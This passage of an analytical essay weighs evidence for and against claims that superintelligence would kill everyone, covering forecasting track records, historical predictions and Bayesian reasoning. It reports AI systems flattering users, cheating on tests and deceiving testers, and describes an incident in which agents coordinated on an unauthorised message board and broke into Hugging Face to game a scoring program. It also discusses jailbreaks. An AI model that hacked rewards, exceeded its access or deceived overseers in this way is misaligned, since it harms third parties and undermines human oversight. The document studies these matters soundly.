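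The two sides compare the alien theory with different alternatives. Suppose someone initially considers three theories equally likely, and thinks that misbehaviour like this was unlikely if making AIs nice is easy, but equally likely under either of the other two.

| Theory | Credence before (per cent) | Chance of such misbehaviour (per cent) | Credence after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AIs nice is easy | 33 | 10 | 9 |
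| AIs have human drives | 33 | 50 | 45 |
| AIs have alien drives | 33 | 50 | 45 |

The list raises the probability of the alien theory from 33 to 45 per cent, and that of the human theory by the same amount. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore say that the list supports them, and so can their critics, but it has not helped anyone choose between the two theories.

To do better, we need to know what each theory predicted beforehand, and both are vague about this. "Alien drives" could explain almost any odd behaviour, and "human drives" almost any bad behaviour, because people have done nearly everything, from flattery to murder. Two of the cases fit a more ordinary theory at least as well. Companies train models partly on whether users like their answers and whether their code passes its tests, so we should expect models to learn to flatter users and cheat on tests.

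Yudkowsky and Soares give more distinctive evidence elsewhere on the same page. Conversations between several chatbots can turn into very strange gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models considered delightful. It is hard to think of a human motive for the gibberish, and the prose is a small example of what the alien theory describes, a taste that only partly overlaps with ours. These cases favour the alien theory more than the blackmail does, but they may be evidence of strange perception or poor judgement instead of strange motives. For example, a person who misunderstood the game might also build the box.

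The same page describes "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules, some of which look bizarre. Barnett and colleagues reply that these show little about superintelligence, since there is no reason to expect its usual inputs to be chosen to confuse it. They are right about deliberate attacks, but a superintelligence would still meet many situations that were unlike its training and that nobody had planned.

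Carlsmith gives a different reason to doubt the assumption in *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs will be alien. Present models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing. He points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that they have to understand early on what people mean by words such as "honesty", which plausibly gives them many human-like concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having a concept of goodness is different from acting on it. They cite chatbots that will explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions.

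Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code also changed Yudkowsky and Soares's view. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call its result "a positive update, albeit a minor one", because good behaviour might spread from one task to others as bad behaviour did. They now think that weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. By conservation of expected evidence, the opposite result should have made them slightly more pessimistic, so their view is testable to some extent. But they doubt that the result matters much for superintelligence, which is the subject of their confident prediction.

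### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger case than any of the six, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

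In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked.

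Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can say that the agents pursued something that only overlapped with what OpenAI wanted, using means OpenAI would never have approved. The incident also resembles Yudkowsky's example of the person who looks for a way around a regulation. But Barnett and colleagues can also claim some foresight, because in November 2025 they named reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) as one of the most plausible future risks from AI. As far as METR could tell, the agents were pursuing a better score, not plotting against humanity.

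A pessimist had made a more specific prediction while GPT-4 was still a leading model. Barnett had asked when training on human ratings would stop producing good behaviour. The pessimist expected this to happen in AIs that pursued goals over long periods, understood their own situation well and were hard for people to inspect. He added that these AIs would be too intelligent to fail by taking instructions too literally. The attack fits this prediction quite well, but he gave no date or probability, so it is hard to judge how much credit he deserves.

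Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had thought about such dangers for years, so we should doubt anyone who now finds the attack obvious. The incident is strong evidence that companies do not yet know how to keep capable agents within their limits. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would want people dead, because agents that cared only about their score and agents with larger ambitions could both have attacked the scoring program.

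The investigators' account of the motive is also uncertain. They had to reconstruct it from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were not genuine.

### Observations that would separate the theories

The agents' behaviour after they reached a top score would have been more informative. An agent with long-term aims has a reason to keep collecting passwords or computing power once its score can't improve, while an agent that cares only about its score doesn't. Researchers could give successful agents harmless opportunities to collect such resources in a sealed test and see whether more capable models take them more often. That result would support the argument that many different goals lead to seeking power. Finding no such increase would count against it, though less so if the models recognised the test.

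To test whether AIs have human or alien drives, researchers could ask judges to tell descriptions of AI misbehaviour from descriptions of human misconduct, with obvious clues removed. If AIs have human drives, the judges should find this hard even when the AIs were in situations very unlike their training. If the drives are alien, the judges should find it easier as the situations become stranger. Researchers could also compare copies of a model that differ only in how long engineers trained them to complete tasks after they had learned from human writing. If the drives are alien, the copies with more of this training should behave less like people.

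Yudkowsky's own advance prediction is testable too. If a model without stable preferences chose at random between each pair of three options, two of the eight possible patterns of choices would be cycles like the one with the fruit, so it would produce cycles about 25 per cent of the time. If capable AIs weigh outcomes as he expects, cycles should become rarer as models improve, including when the options are gambles. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that models' errors became less coherent the longer they reasoned. This seems to count against his prediction, but the paper measured mistakes on tasks, not preferences between outcomes.

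Barnett and colleagues' theory should also be tested. They expect companies to find and correct problems, so each generation of models should exceed its authority less often than the one before, including in tests its developers have never seen. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, but a single setback is compatible with steady progress. Barnett and colleagues could say now how many worse generations in a row would change their minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares could do the same for better ones.

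## How have earlier predictions without examples turned out?

Astronomers and physicists have several times used a theory to predict something that nobody had observed. Some of these predictions came true almost at once, but others failed, including some made by the same people with the same methods.

### Two planets from one theory

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravity was right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He worked out where that planet had to be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at that part of the sky and found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted spot.

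Newton's theory had already passed many tests. Astronomers had used it, for example, to predict the return of Halley's comet in 1759 to within about a month. Le Verrier still got much of the detail wrong. He thought the planet took 217 years to circle the Sun and had 36 times Earth's mass, whereas Neptune takes 165 years and has 17 times Earth's mass. His planet was too distant and too heavy, but the two errors largely cancelled out because a heavier planet further away can pull about as hard as a lighter one closer in.

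In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and it was shifting about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter, perhaps a planet, was circling even closer to the Sun. A country doctor soon reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and astronomers searched for the supposed planet, named Vulcan, for decades. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

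Newton's theory was better tested in 1859 than in 1846, because the discovery of Neptune had confirmed it again. It still failed near the Sun, where gravity is stronger than in most places where astronomers had checked it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about relying on safety methods that have been tested only on weak AI. Their warning applies equally to their own theory, which nobody has tested on a superintelligence either.

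### A chain reaction with a missing element

Leo Szilard, to whom Yudkowsky and Soares compare themselves, had less evidence than Le Verrier. In September 1933, Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions could double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

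The arithmetic was certain, but nobody knew whether such an element existed. Szilard suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. By December 1938 he had given up hope and told the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, that he wanted to withdraw it. That month, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium. Experiments in 1939 showed that each split releases more than one new neutron on average, and in December 1942 a reactor in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

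Szilard correctly worked out what would follow if his condition held, but this did not help him find out whether it did. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition may well be met, but people dispute what would happen next, whereas Szilard could work that out by simple multiplication.

### Two calculations at Los Alamos

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the heat might fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations had persuaded his colleagues that this would not happen. In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave a fuller argument in a Los Alamos report.

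A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature. They therefore didn't need to work out how the fireball would develop. The physics of radiation was well tested, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed a deliberately high rate. They still called for more work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

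Countries have since exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it, so the prediction that it would not ignite was correct. If the prediction had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the error. Similarly, every prediction that humanity would be extinct by now has failed, but anyone alive to check would find this even if some of the dangers had been serious.

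Physicists at the same laboratory predicted that Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, would have the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The result was 15 million. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and all 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Its designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuels fusion, but they treated lithium-7, about 60 per cent of the lithium, as almost inert. In fact, the bomb's fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7, producing more tritium and releasing a neutron. The designers had the laws of nuclear physics right but left out a reaction. They also had little relevant experience, since the only earlier full-scale hydrogen bomb test had used a different fuel.

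The physicists in 1946 did not know a reaction rate, so they assumed it was high, while the designers of Castle Bravo in effect assumed that theirs was zero. A cautious assumption protects only against errors people have thought of, so an overlooked reaction could in principle have undermined the 1946 argument too. Omissions do not always make things more dangerous than expected. Five weeks after Castle Bravo, another bomb in the same series exploded with only about a tenth of its predicted force.

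These cases are famous because they ended dramatically, so they do not show how often such predictions succeed. People can also misjudge in hindsight which ones succeeded. Percival Lowell inferred a ninth planet with about seven times Earth's mass from small remaining irregularities in the motion of Uranus. In 1930, Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from Lowell's predicted position, which seemed to repeat the successful prediction of Neptune. But Pluto has less than a four-hundredth of Earth's mass, far too little to affect Uranus noticeably. The irregularities disappeared when astronomers used Voyager 2's more accurate measurement of Neptune's mass, so the match was a coincidence.

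### When people expected human-level AI

A fairer test would include forgotten predictions as well as famous ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI that researchers had collected from literature dating back to 1950. 95 of them gave a date for AI about as capable as a human. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Experts made 62 of these 95 predictions, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the other 33.

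The experts often disagreed with one another by 50 years or more. About 34 per cent of the experts and 39 per cent of the non-experts expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. The claim was wrong, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

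There was reason to expect poor forecasts of when AI will arrive, because the people making them lack the practice and quick feedback that weather forecasters get. It is also easier to estimate how long steady work will take than when someone will have a new idea.

Thirty-four per cent of the experts' predictions fell in the 16-to-25-year range, which Armstrong and Sotala themselves call weak evidence. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, a fifth would have fallen in that range anyway. The later predictions resemble the failed ones, but that doesn't show they are wrong, since a prediction of "twenty years" made in 2010 is not due until 2030. The stronger result is that the experts' dates looked no different from everyone else's.

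Armstrong and Sotala scored only predictions about dates. They put conditional predictions and claims about how AI would behave into separate categories, which they left for later papers. The prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence belongs in those categories.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event they disagreed about. Christiano expected AI to change the world fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, at one of these contests.

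The AI had to exist before the contest and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Christiano later explained, on the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that a company could neither adjust its system after seeing the problems nor make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its model kept to the contest's time limits and had no internet access. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. According to *GDM also claims IMO gold medal*, the Olympiad itself checked Google's. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so his prediction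 about the hardest problem held up.

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano 8 per cent, so the likelihood ratio was 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. But both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. A forecast of 50 per cent would have beaten Yudkowsky's by a factor of three, and his beat the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent by a factor of seven.

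Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his credence in an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Conservation of expected evidence implies that failure to win gold should have lowered it to about 28 per cent. But he also said that the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, and that neither side had thought about it for long. He later attributed part of his low estimate to a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are, and said that AI's progress in mathematics had been close to the fastest tenth of what he had expected.

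Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, so the medals were mainly evidence that AI had become more reliable.

### Forecasters who published their numbers

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story about AI's progress to superintelligence, in April 2025. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged that vaguer stories are more likely to come true, but said that specific ones were still valuable. The story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so he thought events were about as likely to move slower than in the story as faster.

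*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The project had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 per cent. Its forecast of OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. It had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later judged the lead to be two months at most.

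The overall grade depends on how it is calculated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors prefer to average by category. A mistake in the published graph makes an even larger difference. Time horizons were growing at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central version of the authors' model. Forecasters can avoid such ambiguity by publishing their exact numbers and scoring method beforehand.

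Kokotajlo had also predicted events up to 2026 in a 2021 essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, calls the essay almost entirely right, with some exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda it predicted did not happen.

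In an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics (per cent) | 40 | 41 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming (per cent) | 88 | 81 |
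| OSWorld, using a computer (per cent) | 60 | 73 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity (per cent) | 62 | 82 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (billion dollars) | 16 | 30.4 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem (per cent) | 2 | 0.6 |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but predicted only about half the actual revenue. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. One respondent, who later scored their own answers in Planned Obsolescence, had guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

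An expert panel did worse on a different benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

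People who expect superintelligence soon do not seem to understand AI better than those who expect it later. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group forecast benchmarks quite well, but that half did no better than the rest. Some enthusiasts also predicted far too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it marks as mostly false, and another person's 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year, which it marks as false.

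A forecast can also fail because of one bad input, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the amount of computation needed to train a network comparable to the human brain to estimate when AI would transform the world. According to a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, her rate compounds to a factor of about 4 and the true rate to a factor of 243. She had named this as her least certain input.

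### Yudkowsky's record

Critics often cite Yudkowsky's early doubts about neural networks. In 2008 he ridiculed the hope that programs would become intelligent because they resembled the brain's network of neurons, yet all the leading AI systems are now neural networks. In a 2023 interview, he admitted that GPT-4 had got further than he had expected this approach to go. In a September 2021 conversation published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he also said that GPT-3 had very few applications, and compared it to a self-driving car that was almost worthless economically because it could handle only 99 per cent of situations.

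His defenders can answer that in 2008 he was attacking a bad argument, since resembling a brain does not make a program intelligent. They can also say that GPT-3 did have few uses. This is fair to what he wrote, but even if he said nothing false about neural networks, that doesn't mean he foresaw their success.

Yudkowsky thinks his record looks better when compared with that of Robin Hanson, an economist who debated him in 2008. Hanson expected AI to advance through many separate improvements that gradually accumulated, whereas Yudkowsky expected a few general methods to matter most. In a transcript he published with Christiano, Yudkowsky claims that events have gone even further in his direction than he had expected. Large networks trained by one general method are evidence for his view. However, they also required enormous amounts of data and computing power, and several leading companies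 have stayed close to one another.

Yudkowsky also counts AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as evidence against Christiano's gradual view. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year since 1980. He first estimated that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about six years ahead of this trend. After checking the numbers he raised the estimate to ten, but pointed out that hardly anyone had invested in Go before. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph of progress in stones dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's win.

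Like Ngo, Christiano wanted advance predictions, and he complained that Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as a victory without offering any. Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. But Christiano didn't expect that to happen by now either, so the fact that it hasn't happened doesn't support either view. Yudkowsky himself mainly expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until everyone suddenly died. His record on AI is therefore thin, with one modest win on the Olympiad and a failure to foresee how far neural networks would go.

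In the 2021 transcript he also predicted that, before any AI could conceal its plans completely, a weaker one would avoid some of the actions its makers would notice and dislike, and that they would most likely be pleased with it. OpenAI did better than this in 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because tests had found it more deceptive. But makers who had been fooled in the way he described would not know it, so they could not report it.

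Nearly all the predictions scored so far concern how fast AI gains abilities, how much money it makes or how people react to it, so the scores give little evidence about who is right about a superintelligence's goals. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* remarked that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment the way people grade test scores.

AI 2027 made one prediction about how AI models would behave in public. It said that 2025 would bring no incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. That year, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded anything that users deliberately provoked, and when its authors graded it, they could not tell how much of Grok's behaviour the exclusion covered.

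## How should theory and experience be combined into a degree of belief?

Someone who wants to know when a new kitchen will be ready can go through the remaining jobs with the builder or find out how late the builder's last ten kitchens were. Psychologists call the first approach an inside view and the second an outside view. Robin Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) quotes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who write that an outside view "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar". Forecasters call those cases the reference class and take the base rate from them.

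The outside view often works better for everyday plans. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group asked only to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, which was also when they said they usually finished.

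### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether anyone could take an outside view of AI. Yudkowsky thought no past situation was similar enough. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that a useful comparison doesn't need close matches. He suggested looking at other cases in which people had predicted an event and said it was unlike anything before it. Yudkowsky objected that forecasters couldn't look these cases up and would have to rely on memory, so they would probably recall successes or failures depending on what they wanted to prove.

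In June 2008, Hanson made his own outside-view forecast. He counted four occasions when growth had suddenly sped up, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. The doubling time shrank by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. Dividing 15 years by factors in that range gives a next doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson expected it to be between a week and a month.

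He also noticed that the pioneers of each transition gained less of an advantage than those of the one before. Britain began the industrial revolution, for example, but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that the next transition would cause only moderate inequality, and that an AI in somebody's basement would not take over the world.

In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one, because they understand every part precisely. A student predicting when she will finish an essay should go by when she finished past ones, because the same causes are at work each time. He thought both methods fail when the causes themselves change. For those cases he proposed the weak inside view, which means reasoning about the new causes and drawing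 only "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Human engineers produced this trend, so a forecaster should not extend it past the point where much faster minds take over the engineering. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how fast chips would improve after that, but he would be "downright indignant" if engineers thought a million times faster and progress slowed down.

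Hanson saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own series would not continue as before, so he was not treating it as a law. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had applied to many kinds of growth, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few other people had used or tested.

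Yudkowsky's reasoning about engineers would lead one to expect results like METR's finding that AI is now speeding up AI research at Anthropic. But his method has almost no track record. He could not think of a historical case where it had clashed with a simple extrapolation, and one reader doubted that it did better than chance. Another wanted a list of past questions with the answer each method had suggested, which would be an outside view of the methods themselves.

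The debate also shows that reasoning about causes can miss a possibility. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether programmers would write an AI's code by hand or copy a human brain into a computer. Companies instead built today's systems by training large networks on human writing.

By Yudkowsky's own standard, the weak inside view supports the claim that superintelligence would change the world enormously, because few arguments oppose it. The claim that everyone would die needs similarly lopsided evidence about what training does to an AI's goals, but that evidence is mixed.

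### Which past cases count?

Taking an outside view doesn't make forecasting easier if people can't agree on the reference class. Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, compares two that seem reasonable. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none killed humanity. But about a dozen times, a species has given rise to a more intelligent one, such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time.

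A third class is past beliefs that the world was about to be transformed or destroyed. According to Yudkowsky, another writer dismissed the idea of self-improving AI because such beliefs had supposedly come true 0 per cent of the time.

| Reference class | Record | Chance of catastrophe it suggests (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | none of about 100 killed humanity | 1 |
| More intelligent successor species | all of about 12 replaced their predecessors | 93 |
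| Beliefs that a new world is coming | supposedly none came true | close to 0 |

The figures of 1 and 93 per cent come from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record so that a short run of cases never produces complete certainty. This gives 1/102 for the inventions and 13/14 for the species.

All three classes have weaknesses. No earlier invention could make plans or resist people who wanted to stop using it. Some early human species may have gradually evolved into their successors rather than been killed by them, and none designed the species that followed. Some of the failed prophecies had no serious argument behind them, and people can only count the extinction scares they survived.

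Yudkowsky calls arguing over which past cases to compare a new one with "reference class tennis". He suggests a useful test, which is whether the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. A student's next essay easily passes when compared with the same student's earlier essays. Superintelligence fails when compared with past inventions, because even the printing press and the steam engine have more in common with each other than with a machine that pursues goals. It also fails when compared with animal species, which all evolved, ate similar food and had children.

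Hanson answered that inside and outside views differ only in degree, because both simplify the world, and he wanted to compare how reliable each side's simplifications had been. That is fair, but a forecaster still needs some view of what causes extinction before she can say which past cases are relevant. If she gives the inventions 80 per cent of the weight and the species 20 per cent, her estimate is about 19 per cent. If a different judgement about causes leads her to weight them equally, the same historical record gives an estimate of 47 per cent.

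### When the argument itself may be wrong

An argument from causes can also be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability has really calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

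Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The actual rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many go unnoticed. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

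The formula applies equally to arguments that catastrophe is nearly certain. Say that the case for extinction by superintelligence gives a probability of 0.99 if it is sound, and that the probability is 0.05 if it is not. Someone who trusts the argument 60 per cent should then believe

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.614

or about 61 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, she would have to trust it about 96 per cent. Ord and colleagues mainly discuss very low estimates, but they note that doubt lowers extremely high ones in the same way.

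Consider an argument that the risk is only 0.1 per cent, and suppose the risk is 20 per cent if the argument is wrong.

| Trust in the argument (per cent) | Overall risk if it predicts 99 per cent | Overall risk if it predicts 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 10 |
| 60 | 61 | 8 |
| 80 | 80 | 4 |
| 90 | 90 | 2 |
| 99 | 98 | 0.3 |

An optimist who trusts her argument 90 per cent must therefore estimate the risk at twenty times the figure the argument gives. To keep her overall estimate below 1 per cent, she needs to trust the argument more than 95 per cent. If a pessimist is 90 per cent sure of his argument, his estimate of the risk falls by only nine percentage points, but his estimate of the chance of survival rises from one in a hundred to about one in ten.

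In the formula, theory supplies P(X | A), and past cases help to estimate P(X | not A), the probability a person would give X if the argument were unsound. This fallback should rarely be zero, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If someone's fallback were 50 per cent because she took the successor species seriously, 60 per cent trust in the pessimistic argument would give her a degree of belief of 79 per cent instead of 61.

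Ord and colleagues divide the question of how much to trust an argument into whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are right. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. In the argument about AI, the theory is about how capable agents pursue goals, and the model is the claim that training will produce agents of that kind with the wrong goals. Someone who gives the theory 90 per cent, the model 70 per cent and the remaining reasoning 95 per cent has an overall trust of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 60 per cent, with most of the doubt coming from the model.

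Harms's complaint about multiplying many steps applies to such estimates too. Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If they never go above 90 per cent, the conclusion of an argument with five premises gets at most 59 per cent, and with ten premises at most 35, even if both arguments make the same case. But using only one or two premises can hide how many things have to be true. Carlsmith adds that his total is a lower bound on the risk he estimates, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false.

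A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each deserve 60 per cent trust, the chance that both fail is 16 per cent, and the overall probability in the example rises to 84 per cent. But the counting argument and the analogy with evolution both fail if training reliably produces the goals that developers intend, so together they support pessimism much less than two unrelated arguments would.

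Confidence in one argument also limits confidence in an opposing one. A case for near-certain doom and a case for negligible risk can't both be sound, so nobody can consistently be 60 per cent sure of each. Suppose someone gives each case a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and puts the risk of doom at 99 per cent if the first is sound, 0.1 per cent if the second is, and 20 per cent if neither is. Her overall credence in doom is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.2, or about 38 per cent.

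In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) considers a possible flaw in an argument he defends. A superintelligence might discover objective moral truths and act on them, which could keep people safe. He is sceptical of this but thinks it should have a probability between zero and one, so it lowers the risk without removing it. He estimates the risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent.

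### Should anyone publish a number?

Somebody has to guess the inputs to all these calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on the results. In their view, a government owes people a justification for restricting what they can do, and nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

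Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. An inductive estimate uses past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. A deductive estimate uses a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and no comparable model exists for these. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

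Their best evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

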